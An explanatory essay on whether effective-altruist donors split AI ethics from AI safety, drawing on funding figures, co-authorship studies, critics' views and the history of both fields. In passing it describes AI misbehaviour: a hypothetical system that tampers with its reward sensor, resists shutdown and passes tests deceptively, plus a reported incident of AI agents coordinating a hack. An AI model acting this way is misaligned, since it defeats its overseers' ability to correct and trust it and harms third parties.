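# Did effective-altruist money split AI ethics from AI safety?

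## AI ethics, AI safety and the effective-altruist donors

The fields of AI ethics and AI safety both deal with the harm artificial intelligence can do. People in AI ethics mostly work on harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias, surveillance and decisions nobody is accountable for. People in AI safety, in the sense relevant here, try to prevent a catastrophe from very capable AI systems. Much of the money for AI safety comes from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. Critics say these donors built up AI safety as a separate field at the expense of AI ethics.

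### What each field studies

Discrimination in mortgage lending is a typical problem in AI ethics. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a Washington Post report reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, lists racist algorithms that determine who gets a loan among present harms. If a bank trains a model on its own past decisions, and its loan officers used to turn down Black applicants more often, the model can learn to do the same from addresses and job histories, even when the bank leaves race out of the data. An AI ethics researcher might measure how often the model wrongly refuses people in each group, and might also ask who can appeal and whether the bank should use such a model at all.

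*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay for the foundation Open Philanthropy, gives a good example of an AI safety problem. DeepMind's Atari player learns which controller moves raise the score of a video game, which the program receives as a "reward". A far more capable system with access to the real world could instead alter the sensor that reports the reward so that it always shows the maximum, and then avoid being shut down or repaired. Formally, this is a correct solution to the problem its designers set. The system could also pass every test beforehand, because it might find this option only after it had gained enough skill and data.

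That was a thought experiment in 2016, but by 2026 the field had real incidents to study. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* mentions an independent investigation of OpenAI agents that coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Taken at face value, the term "AI safety" would cover the mortgage model too. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for this reading in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). On their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so work on bias, privacy and misinformation counts. On the contrasting "Catastrophic Conception", the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. They find that many researchers profess the first conception but follow the second in practice. One influential 2021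 paper defined safety research as work that makes machine learning more beneficial, then added an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks".

Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's borders affect what its members read, who gets funding and whom policymakers treat as experts. Even their broad definition of AI safety leaves out two parts of AI ethics: work on whether those who hold power through AI hold it legitimately, and work whose main aim is justice for people AI has already harmed. The dispute about the donors concerns AI safety in the narrow sense, which covers only catastrophic risks.

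### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

Effective altruists at first urged graduates of top universities to take well-paid jobs and give much of their pay to charity, for example to buy mosquito nets against malaria. AI became a higher priority later. Open Philanthropy, an effective-altruist funder, chose causes by how important a problem was, how neglected it was, and how much a donor could do about it. These criteria matter to the dispute because a donor who applies the neglectedness test can agree that biased lending is a grave wrong and still give nothing to fight it, on the grounds that other foundations already fund such work.

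Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. If vast numbers of people may yet live, slightly reducing the chance of losing that future can outweigh a large benefit to people alive now. Critics of AI safety often criticize longtermism, but people can fear an AI catastrophe without being longtermists. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In his essay on risks, he gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, when most people now alive would still be around to suffer the results. Coefficient Giving now plans for the possibility that it arrives within the next few years.

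An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* gives the standard argument that AI poses such a risk, in which a machine uses its superior intellect to gain a decisive advantage over people and its behaviour happens to be incompatible with human well-being. The machine need not be conscious or malicious. A biased hiring program is not an existential risk, even if a million people lose their jobs because of it, since humanity could recover. A donor who ranks problems by the worst outcome they could cause will therefore rank most of AI ethics low.

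### The donors and their reasons

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It began making grants on AI risk in 2015, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*. That year Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016, but at that stage it mainly committed senior staff time, because Karnofsky saw few projects ready to take large sums.

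The donors say they fund AI safety work because the risks it addresses are neglected. Open Philanthropy's spokesman Mike Levine told The Washington Post in 2023 that these risks "were not garnering sufficient attention from others", partly because people thought them speculative. Levine agreed that harms such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response, and said both kinds of harm stem from AI systems that do not behave as their programmers intended.

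Karnofsky had made the fuller case seven years earlier. He had looked for other funders and, apart from Musk, found no private donor of similar size who focused on the risks of advanced AI. He thought mainstream AI researchers had little incentive to work on them. He sorted the risks into misuse, accidents and a third group that included job losses from automation and the inequality that might follow. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was less likely to focus on the third group because those harms would probably come gradually and do less extreme damage, and because they were "somewhat less neglected".

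This is decent evidence that few people were paying for work on AI catastrophe in 2016. It is weaker evidence about AI ethics, because Karnofsky did not compare the two. He discussed surveillance and automation, but not biased algorithms. Most of the groups he found working on AI risk already had ties to effective altruism, and he listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

### How much they have given

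Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a second very large donor for most of 2022. In February he opened the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on the long-run future, including AI. Its staff planned to give away at least $100 million in the first year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September they had committed about $160 million across all their causes. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The episode lasted nine months, so it can explain little of how the two fields came to differ, but it left AI safety more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

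The best-known total comes from July 2023, when the Washington Post reported that Open Philanthropy alone had put nearly half a billion dollars into "developing a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI". Open Philanthropy accepted the number but not quite the description. By its own account, this was everything it had spent on AI in eight years, including part of its giving to effective altruism and existential risk. Less than 5%, or under $25 million, had gone to student groups, courses and similar activities. A reader of the article could easily have taken the whole half-billion for a recruitment budget.

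Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Around then, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* put the funder's AI giving since January 2024 at more than $205 million. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) That figure is now far too low. Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of these commitments run over several years, so the money reaches researchers more slowly than the totals suggest. The category does not mention policy work, so the totals may leave out policy grants.

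The other EA-linked donors are much smaller. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, has estimates for the main ones, many of them best guesses from public information:

| Donor | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
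| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |

In 2025, Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of the money from all the digest's funders, some of which have no particular link to effective altruism. If donors did shape the field, they did so largely through the choices of one organisation and, for most of its history, the fortune of one couple.

Critics have cited larger sums. Fortune (2025) reported in November that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by effective-altruist billionaires. Whether or not the alleged plot exists, the sum no longer seems implausible, since a single funder now expects to commit that much in a year.

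AI still receives a minority of these donors' money. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025. So AI safety received about a third. In November 2026, Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving's commitments to GiveWell's global health recommendations would reach $4.5 billion over three years.

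Much more money may be coming. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic has since listed, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity (KQED, *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*). Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety or AI ethics.

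### How far apart the fields are

Researchers in the two fields keep apart, at least when they write papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who co-authors with whom. They searched 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 in the proceedings of 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They used 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". The search returned many irrelevant papers, so they had a language model read the titles and abstracts and remove papers whose main topic was neither field, which left 6,442.

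Roytburg and Miller used the same search terms to label the papers. A paper that matched only safety terms counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and one that matched both as mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. Roytburg and Miller then labelled each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers, and kept only authors with at least two.

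Of the co-authorship links between these people, 83.1% connected members of the same camp. With two camps of about equal size, the figure would be around 50% if people picked co-authors at random.

However, 51% of the authors with two or more papers were mixed, and the headline figure does not seem to treat them as a separate group. Roytburg and Miller also give a within-camp rate for each side, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, and the three percentages are consistent if every link runs safety to safety, ethics to ethics or safety to ethics. The researchers either left out mixed authors' links or assigned each mixed author to one of the two camps. A single stray keyword is enough to make an author mixed, so the 51% probably overstates how many people work on both subjects. Still, it is hard to reconcile with two communities that never work on each other's topics.

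Few people connect the two camps. Of the shortest co-authorship chains linking each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, 58.0% pass through the best-connected 1% of authors. Roytburg and Miller read this as a sign that the contact is fragile. But when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore reflects the general pattern of co-authorship in this research, where a few people write with many others.

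Co-authorship distances show a similar pattern. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. The figure is lower still for pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0%, and is 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers. AI ethics looks like a loose collection of groups, some of which are no closer to each other than to AI safety.

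None of this can show what caused the separation. Roytburg and Miller, who disclose that they had no outside funding, describe separate conferences, funding streams and departments, but their data don't record who funded whom. The papers in their data begin in 2020, five years after Open Philanthropy's first AI grants, so there is no earlier period to compare. Their definition of safety also covers far more work than the camp the donors built. The search terms include "interpretability", "jailbreaking" and "out-of-distribution", and a paper on making chatbots less likely to produce harmful content counts as safety even if its authors have no connection to effective altruism.

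Differences in training alone could also produce a high rate of within-camp links. Economists and sociologists, for example, seldom write papers together, and donors aren't needed to explain why. To find the effect of the money, one would want the authors' grant records, the same map for the years before 2015, and ideally a comparison with another pair of neighbouring fields that had no such donor.

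## What the charge says, and whether there was one field to split

In November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, *Wired* published the best-known attack on effective altruism's role in AI, Timnit Gebru's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. Gebru is a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias. She had co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, when by her account the company fired her, and had since founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Gebru (2022) wrote that effective altruism was now driving the research agenda in AI, and that this had created a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety.

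That claim is about which systems people build, so someone could accept it and still think that AI ethics and AI safety would have been separate fields without the donors.

### Gebru's account of the money

Gebru said more about her own field in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 public conversation with the philosopher Émile Torres. She recalled hearing, more than ten years earlier, about an effective-altruist conference where the investor Peter Thiel had called AI the most important thing to work on. An acquaintance gave her the longtermist argument for this, which she thought was ridiculous. But the people who believed it were on the fringe of AI, and she could avoid them.

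She said that once they came to be at the forefront of the funding, she could no longer avoid them and felt they were keeping her from doing her job. Her example was the AI company Anthropic, which had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried.

This is one person's memory of a decade-old conversation, but it fits poorly with the idea of a split. Gebru describes strangers she could ignore until they became rich and influential, rather than colleagues who drifted away once donors offered them money. On her account, the money brought the two groups into contact, and they fought.

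Her example also differs from Open Philanthropy's grants because Bankman-Fried bought shares in Anthropic. Such an investment can speed up the building of AI systems, which was the *Wired* essay's complaint, without paying any researcher to leave AI ethics.

The same problem affects the larger sums that critics cite. Gebru and Torres set out their full argument in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (Burrell and Metcalf, 2024), a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. They use the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to DAIR, they argue that the ideals behind much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper, reports their estimate that current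 and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into this bundle, and their view that the pursuit of AGI diverts resources from useful research.

The group includes Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who fund AI safety. It also includes the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the enemies of progress. A total that counts Andreessen's money is therefore weak evidence of how EA-linked donors affected relations between the two research fields.

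Torres has made a stronger causal claim, but it concerns ideas. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed several contributors to the special issue, including Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety. Torres said that the field of AI safety emerged directly from the movement, and that without these ideologies we would almost certainly not be talking about AGI. If so, AI safety and AI ethics had separate origins, and the donors' money enlarged a field that was already different from AI ethics.

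### How effective altruists replied

Some effective altruists answered Gebru with offers of friendship. One post, *how to engage with ai 4 social justice actors*, responded to her earlier remarks on Twitter and said that she and her former colleague Margaret Mitchell should be natural allies of effective altruism. It called their dismissal from Google unfair and a sign of what happens when a few companies hold too much technological power. It conceded that biased algorithms today differ from a rogue AI in 30 years, but said the two communities surely had enough in common to work on. A commenter doubted that Gebru would be open to this and suggested writing for the onlookers.

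After the *Wired* essay, another effective altruist argued that Gebru was wrong to think investors had captured AI safety research for their own ends. The best way to prove her wrong, they wrote, would be to work on the harms she had raised, such as the carbon emissions from training large models, the exploitation of data labelers, and the use of language models for propaganda.

These replies are decent evidence that some people on the AI safety side did not want a feud, but neither addresses the effect of the money. Even a donor who wishes AI ethics well can, by funding only one of the two fields, change which problems a young researcher can afford to study. Open Philanthropy's answer, that it funded risks which others neglected, explains its motives but doesn't address that effect either.

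### What Ahmed and colleagues studied

The main academic work behind the charge is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, published in the same special issue. They argue that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing and judging knowledge. They say the community sustains itself because its efforts to recruit and support members reinforce its research, and the research attracts more members.

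*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes the study as an ethnography in which the researchers observed the community's online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found a close-knit network that relied heavily on trust and reputation, used its own jargon and had a lot of influence on policy for its size. They also saw a danger that its members would all come to think alike.

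Observation of this kind is a good way to learn how a community works, but it cannot show what the community would have been without its donors, and Ahmed and colleagues don't say that it can. They also state that they will not examine AI ethics in depth, so their readers have no comparison. Fairness researchers have their own conferences, jargon and reputations, and a similar study of them might or might not find a similar pattern.

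Ahmed's reasons for starting the project do involve money. She told Hendrix that as a graduate student at Berkeley she used to meet members of this community at AI events, where they were tightly clustered but not mainstream. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's new fund made her think they might be about to get a boost. She said some computer science professors used his money to buy out a semester's teaching and treated it as an ordinary grant, without asking what project was behind it. She suspected that fuller disclosure of such funding would show some voices crowding out others. The suspicion is reasonable, but her study did not measure this. The professors also fit the charge poorly, because they took the money without joining the community.

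In a 2024 interview, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said she did not think the mix of effective altruism and AI safety would have shot to public attention without the hundreds of millions of dollars in its philanthropies. Her claim is about attention, and she named a competing cause for it in the same conversation. Asked about the sudden fear of AI, she said the main thing behind it was the public release of ChatGPT, after which many sceptics on the edges of the community became very concerned. OpenAI would have released ChatGPT whether or not Bankman-Fried had opened a fund in February 2022.

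She also said that treating AI ethics as the opposite of AI safety had never made sense to her, because many people who study the social and political effects of AI, herself included, don't think of their work as AI ethics. So the lead author on the study that critics cite most often does not seem to believe there are two camps that donors could have split apart.

### Three versions of the claim

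Critics who say that money split AI ethics from AI safety may mean that it created the division, widened an existing one, or only made one side larger.

If money created the division, most of today's AI safety researchers would, without that money, be in the same field as the ethics researchers. They would read the same papers and go to the same conferences, and some would work on bias and others on loss of control, much as cancer researchers specialise in different organs. This version of the charge is the easiest to test. It is wrong if the two groups already had different members, questions and meetings before the money arrived.

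In the widening version, there may have been two groups from the start, but they would have stayed closer without the donors, with more joint papers and less hostility. Donors could plausibly have widened the gap by treating AI ethics as already crowded and paying people to work on something else. Ahmed told Overthink that 80,000 Hours, an effective-altruist careers organisation, used to present AI safety as neglected because everybody was working on ethics and nobody on existential risk. This version would be less plausible if links between the fields held steady as the grants grew, or if researchers who never received a grant kept just as far from the other side as those who did.

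But "wider" can mean several things. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites work by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who found that researchers confront the other field, ignore it, coexist with it in separate compartments, or try to build bridges to it. Gebru went from ignoring AI safety to confronting it. She became more hostile to the other side and also had more contact with it, and a count of joint papers would not have shown either change.

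If the money only made AI safety larger, AI ethics would look much the same today without it, and AI safety would be a small field with less influence. This version of the charge is too mild if the grants also drew people or funds away from AI ethics, and too strong if AI companies would have hired just as many safety researchers anyway once their products began to alarm people.

Growth alone can make two fields look further apart, so it is hard to tell from the data whether they have actually separated. Suppose AI ethics and AI safety have the same number of researchers, and everyone picks co-authors at random. Half of all co-author links will then run between the fields. If AI safety triples in size and AI ethics stays the same, three in four researchers will belong to AI safety, and the share of links between the fields will fall to 37.5% (2 × ¾ × ¼), even though nobody has begun to avoid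 the other field. Anyone studying the donors' effect would have to correct for this before blaming them for a fall in collaboration.

Critics often move between these versions without saying so. Jacob Metcalf, one of the editors of the special issue, told Hendrix that most work in AI is already practical and grounded but lacks the money, attention and coherence of the TESCREAL side, which is a complaint about size. He also said that the movement uses its money to build a "funnel" that pulls scientists into one ideology and hides other paths from them. This is closer to widening. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a work on how to evaluate generative AI, calls it simplistic to attribute the divide to financial interests and competition alone, but counts them among the causes. That seems sensible, though it leaves open how much of the divide they explain.

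### Two fields with different origins

"Split" implies an earlier whole. These are the main dates up to 2018:

| Date | Danger from advanced AI | Bias, fairness and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | The mathematician Norbert Wiener warns that machines could come to dominate people | |
| 1996 | | Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum publish *Bias in Computer Systems* |
| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute | |
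| 2005 | Nick Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford | |
| 2008 | | Computer scientists in Pisa publish *Discrimination-aware Data Mining* |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | The first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning meets in Montreal |
| July 2015 | The Future of Life Institute announces its first AI grants | |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears | Kate Crawford criticises talk of existential risk in The New York Times |
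| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy gives about $5.5 million for a new AI safety centre at Berkeley | |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy commits $30 million to OpenAI | |
| February 2018 | The AIES conference on AI, ethics and society meets for the first time, with papers on both subjects | The first FAT* conference, now FAccT, meets in New York |

Fear of advanced AI is much older than effective altruism. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Wiener's warning that as machines grow more capable, the catastrophe of their dominance "comes nearer and nearer". The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was working on the problem years before the Centre for Effective Altruism existed. Globaia's outline of Gebru and Torres's argument dates the Centre to 2011.

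The existential-risk groups had private donors from the beginning. Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple who had made money in the internet business, founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky and paid for its early work. Peter Thiel began to give in 2006. The Oxford institute started with money from the technology author James Martin. The Singularity Institute had funding before most of its concern about AI developed. Its first aim was to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. Torres noted in the Truthdig conversation that Yudkowsky grew more anxious in the early 2000s about what such a machine might do.

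These donors weren't effective altruists, because the movement didn't exist yet, and their gifts were tiny compared with later funding. But they paid a few people to think full-time about a subject that hardly any computer science department would have supported, and without them AI safety might not have had any organisations by 2014. So the ideas came before *effective-altruist* money, but rich individuals helped to keep them going from the start.

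Research on bias began elsewhere. Friedman and Nissenbaum examined software already in use, such as airline reservation systems that favoured some carriers' flights over others. The Pisa group studied how to find discrimination in records of past decisions. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised the 2014 workshop at a large machine-learning conference. None of these people was breaking away from a field that also studied superintelligence. Ahmed similarly told Overthink that people had worked on biased hiring software and faulty face recognition for years before any community called itself "AI safety".

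According to *Studying People to Study AI*, AI ethics and AI safety both took formal shape from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to use AI in practice, with roots in the ethics of technology, the social study of science, and safety engineering. So when the large grants began, there were two young fields, each with its own founding texts, rather than a single mature discipline.

### What the two had in common

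AI ethics and AI safety did share some ground. In 2014 Bostrom and Yudkowsky published a handbook chapter called *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. It opens with a bank that uses a machine-learning program to judge mortgage applications, and a rejected applicant who sues for racial discrimination. This is the standard example of an AI ethics problem, and two of the best-known writers on existential risk started with it before turning to superintelligence.

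*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2015) is another example. Bill Hibbard was affiliated with MIRI, and his main topic was the danger from machines far more intelligent than people. In one of his examples, a chess computer takes apart our infrastructure, and then our bodies, to become better at chess. But he called the goal "ethical AI". He discussed how to build John Rawls's theory of justice into a machine, warned that inequality of wealth could turn into inequality of intelligence, and argued that developers of advanced AI should be transparent about their work.

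The meetings overlapped too. In January 2015, at a workshop on AI and ethics, researchers from MIRI and Oxford presented a paper on "corrigibility", the problem of designing an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off.

All this shows that both groups still used the word "ethics" in 2015, and that people worried about extinction used it willingly. It is much weaker evidence that the two groups formed a single field. Existential-risk writers did most of the borrowing when they took up the language of ethics, and it is hard to find fairness researchers of that period who wrote about superintelligence. Sharing a word and a few workshops is also much less than sharing methods and results.

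### How "AI safety" got its name

David Krueger, who was a founding research director of the British government's AI Safety Institute, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people worried about existential risk adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an effort to make their concern respectable by broadening the field to include more ordinary problems, such as how to stop self-driving cars from crashing. The larger donors were arriving at the same time.

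Krueger's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It fits his description. The running example is a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid that, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees any dirt. A reader who had never heard of superintelligence could find the whole paper reasonable. But *Concrete Problems* lists privacy and fairness as separate questions about AI's effects on society, and covers only accidents.

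So the new label did broaden AI safety, but toward engineering. Krueger says that people used to divide safety into "short-term" and "long-term", and grouped AI ethics with self-driving cars as short-term, although the two were "almost entirely separate" fields. He is recalling the tactics of the existential-risk community as a member of it, so his account of its motives deserves some weight, but it is weaker evidence of how AI ethics researchers saw the matter.

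The broadening succeeded, which annoyed some of the people it was meant to help. Krueger recalls that Yarin Gal, the British institute's other research director, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. Others in the community had popularised "AI existential safety" to stop the dilution of "AI safety". Krueger writes that "AI safety" is now once again shorthand for work on existential risk, though it also covers a larger set of concerns. The Trump administration and parts of the technology industry treat AI safety and AI ethics as one field, lumping AI safety together with "wokeness", and some groups have switched to "AI security" in response.

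"AI safety" would have been a strange label to choose in 2015 if donors or their allies had wanted to separate the field from AI ethics, because anyone who works on harm from AI can claim it, and many have.

### The large grants and the first complaints

The first substantial money funded a fairly broad agenda. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced grants of about $7 million for 37 projects, mostly from the $10 million that Elon Musk had given it. Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million. Whether Musk counts as an EA-linked donor is debatable. The research priorities the institute had published earlier that year included privacy, autonomous weapons, and the effects of automation on jobs, as well as the control of superhuman machines, and the grants covered much the same concerns.

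Open Philanthropy narrowed the agenda when it became the main funder. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky explained why it would probably give less attention to job losses and inequality. That August it granted $5.5 million to Berkeley, and the following spring it granted $30 million to OpenAI. If one has to pick a date when effective-altruist money became large enough to shape the field, it is somewhere between those two grants.

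The public quarrel had already begun. In September 2015 the philosopher Amia Srinivasan published *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a critical essay on effective altruism that has influenced Ahmed's view of the movement. The essay questioned the movement's politics, but it was not about relations between two groups of AI researchers. Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of AI at Microsoft Research, made a complaint closer to today's in June 2016. She wrote in The New York Times that warnings about superintelligence were a distraction from the discrimination that AI systems already caused in policing, advertising and elsewhere. She may not have been the first AI ethics researcher to say this in print, but her article became one of the best-known early statements of the complaint.

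Crawford's article appeared two months before the Berkeley grant, so Open Philanthropy's large grants cannot have caused the disagreement. But the article does not show that money was irrelevant. Near the start, she wrote that Musk's and Bostrom's warnings had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. Unequal attention was already part of the grievance when the sums were perhaps a hundredth of what Coefficient Giving now commits in a year.

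The 2018 conferences are also hard to reconcile with the claim that money divided the field. FAT* grew out of fairness workshops that began in 2014, before any of these grants. AIES first met almost a year after the grant to OpenAI. It grew out of the workshops on AI and ethics where the corrigibility paper had appeared, and it published work on both ethics and safety. Its first meeting included a paper by Ryan Carey on AI systems that resist correction, and in 2019 it published an audit of commercial face-analysis software by Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini.

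### What the order of events favours

The dates are strong evidence against the claim that money created the division. Before the first large effective-altruist grant, the two sides had different founders, worked on different problems and mostly attended different meetings, and at least one prominent ethics researcher had publicly rejected the other side's priorities.

A more careful version of the charge is that the two fields, which were small and still shared some workshops around 2015, might have merged without the donors. This is possible, but a few shared workshops are only weak evidence for it. Fairness researchers had begun to build their own institutions by 2014, and most of them thought the safety researchers' central worry was far-fetched, so they had little reason to merge.

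The order of events fits better with the idea that money widened an existing gap. Large grants arrived when both fields were young and a few million dollars could decide what a new centre worked on, and Crawford and Gebru both mentioned the money when they explained their objections. But the same timing fits equally well with the view that donors only made AI safety larger, and that the gap would have been about as wide without them.

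## Recruiting students and researchers

If effective-altruist money widened the gap between AI ethics and AI safety, it probably did so at universities. A second-year student who hasn't picked a field is easier to recruit than an established fairness researcher, and may well go wherever someone offers a mentor and a stipend. Critics say AI ethics lost people this way. There is plenty of evidence that the money changed careers. But it drew people away from AI ethics only if they would otherwise have worked in that field rather than, say, at a hedge fund, and there is very little evidence about that.

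### The Stanford grants

The best-documented case is Stanford, mostly because of a 2023 Washington Post report, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News. In 2018 Paul Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, began working with Steve Luby, a professor of medicine, to develop a freshman class on preventing human extinction. It covered pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and advanced AI. Edwards expected the students to worry about AI in surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but he soon found that some cared more about whether AI could become as smart as people and destroy humanity.

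Open Philanthropy first supported this work in December 2019. In January 2021, it recommended $1.5 million over two years for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, through which Luby and Edwards planned to offer student fellowships, research, career development and a speaker series (Good Ventures, *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*). It later added $630,000 (Open Philanthropy, *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*). In June 2022, it gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative $400,000 for the Stanford initiative's summer fellowships, which matched students with mentors working on existential risk (Open Philanthropy, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*).

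Open Philanthropy described the $1.5 million in grants as support for student education about global catastrophic risks, so a student could presumably have used the money to study pandemics instead of AI.

The dates slightly weaken the critics' case. If Edwards noticed his students' interest in the first year or so, that interest came before the first grant. But Open Philanthropy had been funding work on AI risk since 2015, and the students could have picked up the idea from effective altruists elsewhere.

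### The student group's plan

The initiative also sponsored a student group. One of its organisers, Gabriel Mukobi, had cared mainly about animal welfare until he joined Stanford's effective altruism club. In 2022 he announced a new group, Stanford AI Alignment. Mukobi's *The Tree of Life* uses a diagram of a tree to explain how the new group would turn students into AI safety professionals.

Under Mukobi's plan, organisers would build a "talent pool" by emailing the whole university, asking professors for a few minutes at the start of their lectures, and offering free food and books to anyone who came to an introductory session. Next came the "funnel", a reading group that worked through a standard course on the technical or policy side of AI risk. Mukobi expected many students to leave at this point, and didn't mind. Promising students who stayed would enter the "pipeline", with regular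 one-to-one meetings, weekly work sessions, retreats and career advice, until they found a job in the field. He guessed that four organisers working ten hours a week could look after 64 people in reading groups and 20 in the pipeline.

Mukobi's funnel was mainly a way to sort people who had already turned up, unlike the ideological funnel that Metcalf complained of. But he also wanted to change students' careers, and he measured success mainly by how many went into AI alignment who would not have done so without the group. He thought many talented students had never heard of the subject and were ending up in finance, tech and consulting. He did not mention AI ethics as a rival.

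The Washington Post quoted his intention to avoid "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". The quote sounds worse out of context. He wanted to wait until the group had a better reputation, and he still planned to ask professors for time in their lectures. But students who first learn about AI's dangers from other students may not hear what the faculty think those dangers are.

Mukobi reported that by June 2023 the group had diverged significantly from some of these plans. It had run a student-led seminar for course credit, with free boba tea at the introduction. 100 students had completed its introductory or intermediate discussions, but there seems to be no public record of what they did next. Mukobi himself went into technical AI governance research. A similar group at Georgia Tech placed at least 15 members in AI safety roles in 2025–26. Khire, yix and colleagues call that an outlier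 year in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, so even a very good year for a student group may yield only a dozen or two recruits.

### What the student groups cost

The Washington Post reported that a student organiser could get $80,000 a year from Open Philanthropy's fellowship, plus $14,500 towards health insurance, and that the student group could claim up to $100,000 a year in expenses.

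Open Philanthropy replied that it prorated the $80,000. A student who took a gap year to organise full-time in an expensive city might get that much, but most grants to organisers were far smaller. It gave one American group's budget as typical: about $2,800 for food at events, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat, or $7,500 in all.

The totals support this reply. Open Philanthropy put about $5.9 million into the organiser fellowship between 2022 and 2024, across more than 100 universities and cities. That is roughly $50,000 per university or city, and some of it went to clubs for effective altruism or rationality rather than AI. The Post's figure was accurate as a maximum but a poor guide to what organisers usually got. Most student clubs pay their organisers nothing, however, so even a modest stipend gave these groups an advantage over an algorithmic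 bias discussion club with unpaid organisers.

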